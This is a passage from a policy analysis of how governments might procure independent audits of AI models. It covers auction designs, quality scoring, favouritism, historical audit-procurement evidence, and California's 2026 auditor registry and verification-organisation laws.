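w(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)

Here F(c) is the share of suppliers with a cost of c or less, and f(c) is the density at c. The last term is the "information rent", the extra money lower-cost suppliers receive because the buyer cannot see their costs and has to offer enough to attract higher-cost ones.

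If w falls as cost rises, an ordinary auction is best. If w rises with cost over the whole range, Manelli and Vincent's result applies and the buyer should choose at random. A government that cares about the total benefit to society can leave out the information rent, which only moves money from the buyer to the supplier, and this makes giving up price competition easier to justify.

In the illustration, a thorough audit is worth €1.2m more than a cursory one and costs €0.5m more. For each thorough auditor the buyer hires through the random draw, it also hires one cursory auditor on average and overpays it by €0.5m. The extra cost of the thorough audit and the overpayment total €1m, which is less than the €1.2m gain, so the draw is better, but by only €0.2m for every two audits.

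### The lowball lottery auction

Quality may also rise steeply with price among the cheapest suppliers and then level off. A €0.9m audit might be much better than a €0.4m one, while a €1.4m audit might be only slightly better than the €0.9m one. A buyer in this position wants price competition among the more expensive suppliers but not among the cheapest.

Lopomo and colleagues designed the "lowball lottery auction" for this case. The buyer announces a floor price and a reserve price and accepts only sealed bids between the two. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. If two or more suppliers bid the floor, the buyer picks one by lot and pays it the floor price. Cheap suppliers can still take part, but they gain nothing from being the cheapest.

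Bidders do best by bidding their true cost, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they are paid. Suppose, with invented figures, that the floor is €0.6m, the reserve is €1.2m and an auditor's cost is €0.8m. If it bids €0.9m and its best rival bids €0.85m, it misses a job that would have earned it a €50,000 profit. If it bids €0.7m and its best rival bids €0.75m, it wins the job but makes a €50,000 loss. Bidding €0.8m avoids both mistakes, whatever the others do. An auditor with a cost below €0.6m should bid the floor, and one with a cost above €1.2m should stay out.

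Lopomo and colleagues give an example with two suppliers. Each supplier's cost, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the supplier's work is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer. An ordinary auction and a random choice both give the buyer an average surplus of 0.33. A price floor of 0.75 raises that surplus by more than 10%, to about 0.37.

The buyer should keep raising the floor as long as w for a supplier whose cost equals the floor is at least the average w of all cheaper suppliers. In the example, w(c) is 2c − 2c², and its average below a floor p is p − 2p²/3. With c = p, the two are equal at p = 3/4, which is the best floor. The best floor does not depend on the number of bidders, and it is higher when quality depends more strongly on cost. Extra bidders help the buyer when this floor is used, but in an ordinary auction they can hurt the buyer by making a very cheap and very poor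 winner more likely.

Lopomo and colleagues applied their method to Italian public works to see how much money might be at stake. They used an existing estimate of bidders' costs and measured quality by delays and cost overruns. They did not know how closely quality followed cost, so they tried a range of assumptions. With the strongest possible link, the lottery auction raised the buyer's surplus by 15% over a lowest-price auction. With a moderate link the gain was about 2.5%, and with no link the best design was an ordinary auction. They describe the exercise as a demonstration of the method and not a policy recommendation. That seems right, since the size of the gain depends almost entirely on how strong they assumed the link to be.

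The theory also leaves out repeat business, collusion and suppliers' decisions about whether to bid. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) has since shown that a related "bid-restricted auction" is optimal under mild conditions, so the case for limiting how low suppliers can bid does not depend on one model.

A buyer of AI audits would have trouble setting the price floor, because the floor has to reach the cost of thorough work to do any good, and the buyer may not know that cost. DSIT's estimate for its cyber and autonomy contract, for example, was only half the amount in the signed contract. In the illustration, a floor of €0.7m is worse than no floor, because thorough auditors still cannot compete at that price, and the buyer pays €0.7m for cursory work and nets €0.02m.

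A generous floor also attracts cursory auditors. At a fixed €0.9m, a cursory auditor makes €0.5m if it wins, while a thorough one only covers its costs. With five candidates, each cursory firm can expect to make €0.1m on average by entering the draw. More of them would enter, and once the share of thorough candidates fell below 42%, the lottery would no longer be worth its price. A buyer using a lottery would therefore need to keep unqualified firms out, for example by testing their skill before bidding.

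### Average-bid auctions

Governments in several countries have tried to discourage very low bids by choosing a winner near the average. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) describes one such rule in Italy. Firms offered a percentage discount on a maximum price set by the buyer. The buyer set aside the top and bottom 10% of discounts and averaged the rest. It then averaged the remaining discounts above that average to get a threshold. The highest discount below the threshold won.

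Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 40%. Excluding the lowest and highest, the average is 17%. The discounts above that average are 18, 20 and 24%, and they average 20.7%. The firm that offered 20% wins, although two others offered larger discounts.

The rule gets rid of reckless bids, but it also gives firms little reason to compete. Each firm tries to predict the others' bids. In Decarolis's theoretical model, every firm offers no discount and the winner is random. Real firms did offer discounts, but in Turin almost all of them were close to 18%, apparently because firms could look up past winning discounts. The rule also makes it easy for a group of firms to shift the average by submitting several bids.

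In *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, Decarolis (2017) used data from later Italian auctions to estimate that the average-bid rule would fail to select the lowest bidder two-thirds of the time. Although a buyer worried about quality might welcome that, an average-bid auction is roughly a lottery at a high price, so it attracts many bidders. Turin's average-bid auctions drew about 60 bidders each. After the city switched to the lowest price, the number fell to about eight, although some of the 60 were probably members of bidding rings.

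A simpler objection to using the Italian rule for AI audits is that tenders may attract too few bidders. The rule applied only with at least five bidders, and otherwise the contract went to the lowest acceptable bid. DSIT's chemistry and biology tender attracted three.

### What lowest-price awards did in Turin

In January 2003, after a large case of collusion in its average-bid auctions became public, the city of Turin began giving all its works contracts to the lowest acceptable bid. The surrounding county followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other local authorities from copying it. Decarolis could therefore compare the change in outcomes in Turin with the change in similar northern Italian authorities that probably would have switched too if allowed. He looked mainly at simple roadworks with a maximum price between €300,000 and €5m.

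| Effect of switching to the lowest price | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | up about 13 points | up about 8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the maximum price | up about 6 points | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delays, as a share of the agreed time | up about 28 points | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
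| Time taken to award the contract | 24 to 34 days longer | 35 to 59 days longer |

The city saved about €180,000 per contract at the auction but lost much of that later. The published version, *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014), puts the loss from renegotiation at half of the savings or more. In the city's own figures, the loss is slightly less than half, at 6 points out of 13. Even after overruns, switching to the lowest price saved each authority about 8% of the maximum price.

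The county seems to have avoided most of the trouble by checking bids more carefully before accepting them, though this meant smaller discounts and longer waits. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two authorities that also differed in other ways. The county relied more on central government money, so it was less able to pay for overruns.

The evidence that lowest-price auctions reduce prices is stronger than the evidence that they lead to worse work. When Decarolis allowed each authority its own trend over time, the higher discounts remained, but the increases in overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. His main results are consistent with an American study he cites, in which Lisa Cameron examined 93 long-term electricity contracts and found that lowest-price auctions raised the probability of a breach by 50% compared with negotiated contracts.

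Decarolis could not observe the quality of the finished roads, and quality is what matters most in AI audits. A road builder that bids too low runs out of money, and the buyer gets a delay or a demand for more. A cursory auditor, however, can hand in a clean report on time and within budget. If a government began awarding audits to the lowest bidder, the audits might get worse without any rise in recorded delays or cost overruns.

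### Questioning low bids, or fixing the price

A buyer can ask a bidder to explain a low price instead of letting a formula remove the bid. Some rules flag a bid as "abnormally low" if it falls far below an engineer's estimate of the cost. Italian authorities could reject a discount they judged implausibly large, and they rejected the best offer in about 10% of the lowest-price auctions in Decarolis's later data. Reforms in 2006 gave the bidder at least 15 days to justify its price in writing, at least five more days to answer the engineers' comments, and then a hearing.

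A buyer with enough contracts can afford to check bids. Decarolis estimates that employing two engineers for the length of the longest delay he found would cost about €19,000, against savings of €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. Small authorities found checking harder because they ran few auctions and the rules required them to use their own staff. In 2008, the national government forced many authorities to use lowest-price auctions for larger contracts. Some complained that they could not check bids properly, and the government reversed the policy in 2011. Decarolis recommends a shared office that checks bids for many authorities. Public buyers of AI audits would probably need one even more, since most will buy only a few audits a year.

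Checking a price for AI testing is also harder than checking one for a road. Italian engineers could estimate a road's cost by multiplying quantities of materials and labour by prices from an official regional list. No such list exists for adversarial testing, though a buyer could ask how many days each named expert will spend on the job and how much computing the tests will need. A bidder with a good explanation for its low price, such as having already built the tests, could then stay in the competition, whereas an automatic cut-off would exclude it.

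A check on prices catches only low bids, however. In the illustration, if a lone cursory auditor learned that the buyer questions any bid below €0.8m, it could bid €0.85m. It would pass the check, beat the thorough auditors and leave the buyer with a loss of €0.13m. So the buyer has to check what work the auditor plans to do, and later whether the auditor did it.

The other option is to fix the price, here at €0.9m, and have the auditors compete on quality. If the buyer cannot judge their proposals at all, the result is the same as the random draw, with a net value of €0.42m. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of picking a thorough auditor adds €0.12m. So even a fairly poor method of judging quality could pay for itself, provided that cursory auditors cannot easily learn to write impressive proposals.

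### Evidence from municipal audits

The closest evidence from an audit market comes from Florida. Until 1993, the state barred bidders for local government audits from disclosing their prices early in the selection. *The introduction of price competition in a municipal audit market* (2005) found that after Florida lifted the restriction, fees fell and work moved from the six largest accounting firms to smaller but established ones.

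This seems to contradict the argument so far, because the winners were experienced local-government auditors. The study concludes that the change mainly made good audits more affordable. But that conclusion depends on treating an office's experience in the sector as a sign of quality, and an experienced office can still rush an audit if the fee is too low to cover careful work.

Florida had also not made price the deciding factor. According to the Florida Auditor General, state law now forbids local governments to make fees the sole or predominant reason for choosing an auditor. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) requires a committee to set factors for evaluating the firms, which must be licensed accountants qualified to work to government auditing standards. Florida's experience therefore suggests that price competition can be harmless among firms that have already met a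 professional standard, which AI auditors do not yet have.

Outside Florida, many governments seem to have relied much more heavily on price. *Auditor Preference* (Hackenbrack and Shor, 2012) cites a 1987 report by the US General Accounting Office, which found that many government bodies chose auditors mainly on price. In the paper's own data on municipal audits, fees fell as the number of viable competitors rose, but they also depended on how much better the winner was than the next-best firm. So if only one AI auditor can do a job well, bids from several weaker firms may do little to lower its price.

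### When the cheapest auditor is also the best

Everything above assumes that better audits cost more to produce. Hackenbrack and Shor's model makes a different assumption, that each firm's cost is a matter of luck and unrelated to its quality. If costs are spread evenly between c̄ − θ and c̄ + θ, the expected price in a lowest-price auction with n bidders is

c̄ − θ(n − 3)/(n + 1)

For instance, if bidders' costs range from €0.6m to €1.2m, the expected price is €1m with two bidders and €0.8m with five. The winner is on average no worse than the other bidders, so the buyer saves money without giving up quality.

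An efficient specialist can make the auction work even better. Suppose, in the illustration, that one auditor has already built good automated tests for earlier clients and can do a thorough audit for €0.35m. It can underbid the cursory auditors and win at about €0.4m, giving the buyer a net benefit of €1.52m. If the buyer instead chose at random from this specialist and four cursory firms and paid €0.9m, its net benefit would average only €0.06m. If the buyer has misjudged how cost and quality are related, a remedy for adverse selection can be much more expensive than the problem.

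SecureBio's plan to reuse its biology tests for the European Commission suggests that such specialists are plausible. Donations can also let an auditor bid low without doing worse work. METR, for example, has plenty of donated money and could probably charge a public buyer very little. But a very low price can also have a worse explanation, such as the auditor expecting to earn the money back later from the company it is auditing.

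*Do Clients Get What They Pay For* (2018), a study of company audits, found that auditors who charge more provide more assurance on average. But when the fee for a particular job was unusually high, it did not reflect extra effort to improve quality. A high price may therefore help a buyer guess which firm is better, but paying the chosen firm more will not necessarily make it work harder.

Inspecting contractors' work can also improve it at little extra cost. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) examines an Italian utility that began to inspect its contractors' work and to award contracts on past performance as well as price. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of the items inspected, at virtually no extra cost to the utility. A buyer of AI audits, however, would find it much harder to inspect the work.

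The link between cost and quality in AI auditing probably depends on the task. Once a good benchmark exists, running it on another model is cheap, so an experienced specialist may well be the lowest bidder. Adversarial testing takes many hours from scarce experts, so an unusually low bid more likely means fewer hours. Awarding a contract on price is also safer when the buyer can check the quality of what it receives, as it can with a cyber range but not with a report that found no problems.

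## Scoring quality alongside price

A buyer can mark each bid for quality and combine the marks with price using a scoring rule, a published formula that ranks the bids. This method is common in Europe. In 2021, public bodies awarded 57% of contracts above €150,000 on price and quality together (Camboni, 2023). For audits, though, the marks may measure how well an auditor describes its work rather than how well it will do it.

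### What a quality mark costs

Suppose auditor A bids £5m and earns 85 quality marks out of 100, while auditor B bids £3m and earns 70. The buyer uses the weights DSIT gave for its cyber and autonomy contract: 70 for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value. DSIT's notice contains no formula for turning prices into points, so this example assumes a common one, in which the lowest bid gets all 20 price points and any other bid gets 20 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Both bidders earn the same marks for social value, so the totals leave those out.

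| Illustration (invented bids, assumed price formula) | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality mark | 85 | 70 |
| Price | £5m | £3m |
| Total with weights of 70 for quality and 20 for price | 59.5 + 12 = 71.5 | 49 + 20 = 69 |
| Total with weights of 50 for quality and 40 for price | 42.5 + 24 = 66.5 | 35 + 40 = 75 |

A wins with the first pair of weights and B with the second. Each pair sets an implicit price for quality. With 70 and 20, A would beat B at any price up to about £6.3m, so the buyer would pay up to £3.3m more for A's 15 extra marks, or about £220,000 a mark. With 50 and 40, A's limit falls to about £3.7m and a mark is worth about £46,000. A buyer should work out the price per mark before it publishes the weights, because someone who would never agree to pay £220,000 for one mark may still think 70 and 20 is a sensible balance.

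Cautious marking can also cancel the effect of a high weight on quality. Suppose the markers had given A 80 and B 75, perhaps because they were reluctant to mark down a respectable firm. With 70% of the weight on quality, A's lead on quality would be worth only 3.5 points, and B would win by 72.5 to 68.

The assumed price formula also lets a losing bid of very low quality change which other bidder wins. With weights of 50 and 40, B beats A. Suppose a third auditor then bids £1.2m and earns only 20 quality marks. Its price is now the lowest, so A and B both lose price points, but B loses more. A gets 52.1 points, B gets 51 and the newcomer gets 50. A wins only because the newcomer took part, so A would have a reason to encourage such a firm to bid. The buyer can prevent this by rejecting bids below a minimum quality mark before it compares prices, or by fixing in advance how many points a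 bid loses for each extra £100,000.

### What scoring can achieve

The economic theory of scoring mostly concerns rules of the second kind, in which each extra pound costs a bidder the same number of points. If Q stands for the quality a supplier offers, p for its price and φ(Q) for the credit the buyer gives that quality in money, the score is

φ(Q) − p

If a supplier needs a score of t to win, the highest price it can charge is φ(Q) − t, where φ(Q) is the credit for quality Q. If the work costs c(Q), its profit is φ(Q) − c(Q) − t. The required score t does not affect which Q is most profitable, so the supplier should add another week of testing whenever the credit for that week exceeds its cost. Competition affects only how much of the surplus the supplier gives up through a lower price.

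Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, build on this reasoning. They let suppliers differ in several ways at once, so the cheapest firm for a basic job may not be the cheapest for a better one. They find that scoring is always better for the buyer than setting a minimum standard and then choosing on price. With a minimum standard, a firm that could do much better work for a little more money has no reason to offer it. If the auction is open or bases payment on the second-best score, scoring also does at least as well as a "beauty contest", in which the buyer asks for good quality but doesn't say how it will compare the bids. Asker and Cantillon (2010) add that scoring does better than bargaining and often comes close to the best possible procedure.

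*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) showed that the credit for quality should often be smaller than the quality is worth to the buyer, because a generous credit lets efficient firms keep more of the benefit as profit. The example from the first section, in which a thorough audit is worth €1.2m more than a cursory one, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the buyer could verify thoroughness, and one thorough auditor with a cost of €0.9m faces one cursory rival with a cost of €0.4m.

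| Illustration (invented figures): credit for a thorough audit | Winner | Price | Buyer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.2m, its full extra value | Thorough | just under €1.6m | €0.32m |
| €0.6m | Thorough | just under €1.0m | €0.92m |
| €0.4m | Cursory | just under €0.5m | €0.22m |

With the full credit, the thorough auditor can charge so much that the buyer ends up no better off than with a cursory audit at cost. Halving the credit nearly triples the buyer's net value. But the cursory auditor wins if the credit is less than the €0.5m difference in cost between the two audits. A buyer that doesn't know this difference would be wise to risk setting the credit too high rather than too low.

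The buyer also has to stick to its rule after seeing the bids, when it may be tempted to follow its real preferences instead. Asker and Cantillon think public buyers can do this fairly easily, because the published rule is usually legally binding.

### When the mark rewards a promise

These results assume that the winner delivers the quality it offered. American highway departments come close to meeting this assumption with "A+B bidding", in which a builder offers a price and a number of days. The department multiplies the days by the daily cost of the roadworks to drivers and adds the result to the price. Asker and Cantillon report that 38 states used the method by 2003. It works because anybody can check whether the builder finished on time.

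An auditor's proposal to "probe the model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities" contains nothing a buyer can count. In the illustration, a cursory auditor could write the same proposal as a thorough one, get the same quality marks and win on price. Scoring quality would then add paperwork, but the lowest price would still win. If the marks differed only because the markers had different tastes, a high weight on quality would be no better, because the winner would be chosen largely by chance and bidders would have little reason to keep their prices down.

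A scoring criterion is useful only if it is hard for cursory auditors to fake, or if the buyer can write what earned the points into the contract and check it later. For example, Florida's statute on local government audits, as quoted in an opinion by the state's Attorney General, requires a written contract that contains "all provisions and conditions" of the procurement.

### Criteria for AI auditors

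The criteria used in older audit markets are a reasonable starting point. *Cumulative Evaluation Matrix* (2026), a scoring sheet from a Florida audit tender, covers the firm's record on comparable government work, the people it will assign, the hours and seniority it plans for each part of the audit, and its sampling methods. A buyer of AI audits could use similar criteria and add secure facilities and experience working with access to models.

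Named staff are probably the most informative item on this list, because a firm cannot easily make up a well-known researcher. But it can name her in the bid and send someone else. In a field this small, it might also promise the same person to two buyers for the same month. The buyer can ask what else each person has agreed to do, write their names and hours into the contract, and pay less if the firm sends a substitute without the buyer's approval. Strict terms may deter good firms, because researchers change jobs often and a firm may refuse to guarantee that none of them will leave.

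A buyer can judge from past reports whether an auditor can design a test and reason about the results. But a bidder will send its best reports, and members of a consortium may each claim credit for work that one of them did. The buyer should therefore ask for a complete list of past clients and choose which to call. Some of the best evidence may still be missing because the audited company redacted it, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Since the past reports are already written, the most a contract can do is require the people who wrote them to do the new work.

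The method statement, in which the bidder explains how it will carry out the audit, deserves the most suspicion because good prose is easy to produce. It becomes more useful if the bidder has to commit to quantities, such as 400 hours of adversarial testing by people with a stated background, and to keep logs that the buyer or a second expert can read. PSAA (Public Sector Audit Appointments), which appoints auditors for most English councils, monitors firms against their method statements. But an auditor can pad the 400 hours with attacks that it knows will fail, so somebody with the right skills has to read a sample of the logs.

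Buyers have little reason to give marks for secure facilities. A bidder can describe a secure room it hasn't built, or show a certificate that covers a different office, but an inspector can find this out in a day. Once a facility is secure enough for the material, more security doesn't improve the audit. The buyer can therefore make adequate security a pass-or-fail condition and keep a right to inspect during the contract.

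Experience of model access is harder to score. A bidder might describe ordinary paid use of a model as "access", so the buyer should ask who granted it, what the auditor could see and which tests it ran. The criterion also favours organisations that AI companies have already given access, and these organisations may want to be invited back. The buyer would do better to arrange access to the model and offer it to whichever auditor wins, so that bidders need to show only that they can use it.

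All five criteria are substitutes for seeing the auditor at work, which a practical test with a planted fault would come closer to.

### Favouritism

Anyone who awards quality marks can also steer the contract. In the example with weights of 70 and 20, a marker who lowers A's quality mark from 85 to 81 gives the contract to B, and nobody could prove that the lower mark was dishonest. With weights of 50 and 40, a marker who wanted A to win would have to widen the gap between the two quality marks by more than 17, which would be much harder to explain.

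Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *Auction Design and Favoritism*, assume that the official who judges quality may have a deal with one of the bidders, which gives the buyer a reason to limit the official's discretion. Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive Procurement with Corruption*, study an official who takes bribes to inflate quality scores. An efficient firm can no longer be sure of winning, because it would have to cut its price too far to overcome a rival's inflated score. The buyer's best response is to put less weight on quality and more on price.

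For AI audits, this advice conflicts with the reason for scoring quality, because shifting weight to price makes bribery less profitable but also helps auditors who do cursory work. A buyer would probably do better to keep a high weight on quality and award marks for things a second person can verify, such as hours and named staff, than to reduce the weight of vague criteria.

Officials can favour a supplier without being bribed. They may prefer one they know, or describe the job so poorly that only the current supplier understands it. In the 1980s, a community action agency in Michigan asked five accounting firms for proposals without telling them which period to audit or which standards to follow. The winner had audited the agency before, and later said that only a firm familiar with the programme could have answered properly. Federal reviewers found the resulting audit unacceptable.

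Buyers have three common safeguards, and each has a price.

- *Blind marking* hides the bidders' names. It suits a method statement, but the buyer would have to mark staff and past reports separately, since these identify the firm. In a field with so few auditors, an expert may recognise the author of a method statement anyway.
- *Several markers* make one dishonest mark less powerful. If the buyer averages three markers, a lone cheat would have to take about 11 marks off A instead of four. But people who can judge an adversarial testing plan are scarce, and many will have worked with one of the bidders.
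- *Published reasons* let a losing bidder challenge a strange mark. They also take time to write, can reveal sensitive details of a test, and teach weak firms what to put in their next proposal.

Closer scrutiny can even discourage competition. *Distortion by Audit*, a study of public purchasing in Chile, found that procurement audits led public bodies to use auctions less, reduced competition among suppliers, and made small, local and incumbent firms more likely to win. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions, so officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny had reason to avoid auctions. If a government adds safeguards to tenders for AI audits, it should examine direct awards at least as closely.

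### The 1987 study of audit procurement

The best evidence that careful selection goes with better audits is old. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *CPA Audit Quality* that accountants had failed to comply satisfactorily with auditing standards in 34% of their governmental audits. Congress then asked whether the way public bodies hired their auditors had contributed to these failures.

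GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1987) surveyed a random sample of 210 bodies that had hired accountants to audit their federal funds, and 70% replied. GAO weighted the replies to represent about 5,800 audits. Federal inspectors had already independently rated the quality of each audit by examining the auditor's working papers. They rated an audit unacceptable if the auditor had skipped or failed to document substantial parts of the required work, or had found serious problems and not reported them.

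More than 20 experts helped GAO to define four elements of a sound purchase:

- *Competition*: the body tried to identify at least two possible bidders.
- *Solicitation*: it gave bidders at least four items of information about the job.
- *Technical evaluation*: it considered at least three factors besides cost, including the firm's approach, staff or experience.
- *Written agreement*: it had a contract with specific terms on matters such as the work and the deadlines.

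| Element | Bodies that fell short | Unacceptable audits among those that fell short | Unacceptable audits among those that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 33% | 59% | 21% |
| Solicitation | 29% | 55% | 25% |
| Technical evaluation | 43% | 49% | 23% |
| Written agreement | 46% | 45% | 24% |
| All four together | 58% | 46% | 17% |

(GAO also prints 55% in place of the 59% for competition, but 59% fits better with its other figures.)

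The differences are large, but they do not prove that better purchasing caused better audits. Only 12% of the bodies that paid less than $1,000 met all four criteria, compared with 82% of those that paid more than $75,000. Small jobs tended to go to small accounting firms, which had more trouble with the standards. Some of the gap between 46% and 17% may therefore reflect job size. GAO did not report the comparison separately for each size, and it did not verify what the public bodies said about their own procedures.

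The four elements also overlap, so the table cannot show the effect of technical evaluation alone. A body that invited several bids was probably also more likely to write a proper contract.

GAO's case studies illustrate how the selection process could affect audit quality. A housing authority in Georgia chose the lower of two bids without asking about qualifications. The winner's audit was unacceptable, and he admitted that he knew little about auditing housing authorities and would probably have lost if experience had counted. A human services department in the Denver region asked five firms for CVs, references and a proposed approach, but seems to have chosen almost entirely on cost. The inspectors found that the low bid did not allow enough hours for a good audit.

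The buyer's expertise also mattered. Among bodies that involved a financial official in the purchase, 66% met the criteria for technical evaluation, compared with 36% of the others. A ministry buying an AI audit would need someone who understands model testing in the same role, and may have to borrow that person from a government institute.

GAO's *How to Avoid a Substandard Audit* (1988), a handbook for public bodies, added planning the purchase and monitoring the auditor to the agency's list of basic elements. Even small buyers can do some monitoring. The 1987 report suggests checking that the promised staff are doing the work and briefly hiring a consultant to observe the auditor's work.

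### Later evidence on audit procurement

Later research supports GAO's advice on contracts but complicates its advice on long appointments. Copley et al. also studied audits of federal assistance programmes, and found significantly fewer breaches of professional standards when the contract included penalties or other remedies for poor work. Breaches were more common under fixed fees, which fits the worry that an auditor on a fixed fee gains by working fewer hours. Substandard audits were also more likely the longer the auditor had worked with the client. GAO had recommended five-year contracts, partly because experts told it that auditors do their best work once they know the client. That recommendation is compatible with the finding if the buyer actually reopens the competition every five years, but a buyer shouldn't treat a long relationship as a sign of quality.

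A firm's fame is not much of a guide to quality either. Samelson, Lowensohn and Johnson (2006), in *The determinants of perceived audit quality and auditee satisfaction in local government*, surveyed 302 finance directors. The directors linked quality with expertise but did not rate the five largest accounting firms any higher, although those firms charged significantly more. *Auditor specialization, perceived audit quality, and audit fees*, based on 241 finance directors in Florida, found that specialist auditors were seen as better and did not charge more. These findings are encouraging for small AI evaluators that bid against large consultancies. But the finance directors were judging audits of their own organisations, and one of the qualities they linked with a good audit was responsiveness to the client, which might mean replying promptly or being easy to persuade.

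Many public bodies do not score quality. *Procurement practices and the municipality auditing market* found that most Portuguese municipalities select an auditor directly and on the lowest price, though those with more sophisticated procurement do so on the lowest price less often.

In England, PSAA weighted quality and price equally when it bought audits for councils in 2017, then moved to 80% quality and 20% price in 2022. It is hard to tell whether the change produced better audits. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report for the 2023/24 audits* (2025) describes a backlog of unaudited accounts and a shortage of capacity that go back to 2019, and the government has since imposed deadlines to clear the backlog.

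The shortage also weakened PSAA's power over the firms it had chosen. Under the new contracts, an auditor that fails to meet the required standard must carry out an agreed plan to fix the problems. In principle PSAA can also remove the auditor, but PSAA's *What metrics will be in the contract* calls this power "largely moot" because there are no spare auditors. PSAA had needed several rounds of procurement to find enough firms. A public body that hires one of the few organisations able to test a frontier model would have the same trouble enforcing its contract, however carefully it had scored the bids.

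## Testing and licensing auditors before they can bid

A public buyer can check auditors before letting them bid, then compare proposals and prices from only those that pass. *Registration* records who an auditor is and what it claims to do. *Accreditation* compares its procedures, staff and independence with a standard. *Performance testing* measures how many of a model's known faults it finds. California and Illinois have both passed laws on who may audit AI companies, but neither requires performance testing, the only one of these checks that shows whether an auditor can find faults.

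In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients see impressive LinkedIn profiles but cannot tell whether the person has ever done this kind of work. He would build accreditation first. Fathom agrees, but it is not a neutral party. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that it sponsored one of California's two laws. Fathom also concedes that auditors' existing credentials often prove very little.

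### California's registry

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, creating a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a company followed a safety plan that California requires would probably count, but a stand-alone test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might not. Governments have so far bought more tests like this than compliance checks.

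Registering is easy. Under the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor gives its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and, if it makes claims about the accuracy of the auditor's methods, explain the basis for them. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, and public buyers should not treat it as one.

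The duties that come with registration are more useful. The audit team must together have the skills the audit needs, including specialist ones. The auditor may not examine its own work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months worked at the audited company on the subject of the audit. Its report must list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access. It must keep its evidence for ten years, so that if a fault is found later, an investigator can find out whether the auditor looked for it.

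The legislature weakened one rule before passing the bill. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Enforcement depends on complaints. California's Government Operations Agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation. The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's employees, because they can see how carefully it worked and the law protects them from retaliation.

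### Independent verification organisations

SB 813, signed on the same day, adds a form of accreditation. The Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge companies market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result of the assessment.

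The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO. The grounds it must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Missing a serious fault is not listed, though the agency could treat such a failure as conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. It could probably also require a planted-fault test without a new law, because SB 813 leaves the application requirements and criteria to the agency.

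No company has to hire an IVO, but the law gives companies some incentive to do so. A company sued for harm caused by its AI can point to an audit that followed a standard identified under the law. A court would treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. The law firm summary on Mondaq suggests that the audit might count as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear.

A public buyer could avoid much of the work of checking auditors' staff and conflicts of interest by limiting a tender to IVOs, but it still would not know which of two IVOs was more thorough.

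### The September order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

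Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as dates for the registry, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* supports the later one. If the agency meets its new deadline, the registry will be open for 13 months before anyone has to use it.

The order also set a 16 November deadline for recommendations on stronger rules, and Newsom published the resulting report on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

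The report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of one that lacks independence or technical expertise. To revoke a licence for weak expertise, the state would need a way to measure the expertise of auditors it has already approved, such as a performance test repeated every few years.

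More radically, the report suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The state would then have to choose among licensed auditors, so it would need to know more about them than whether they met the minimum standard.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has supported independent verification. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. He supports the plan but warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

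### Illinois's competence clause

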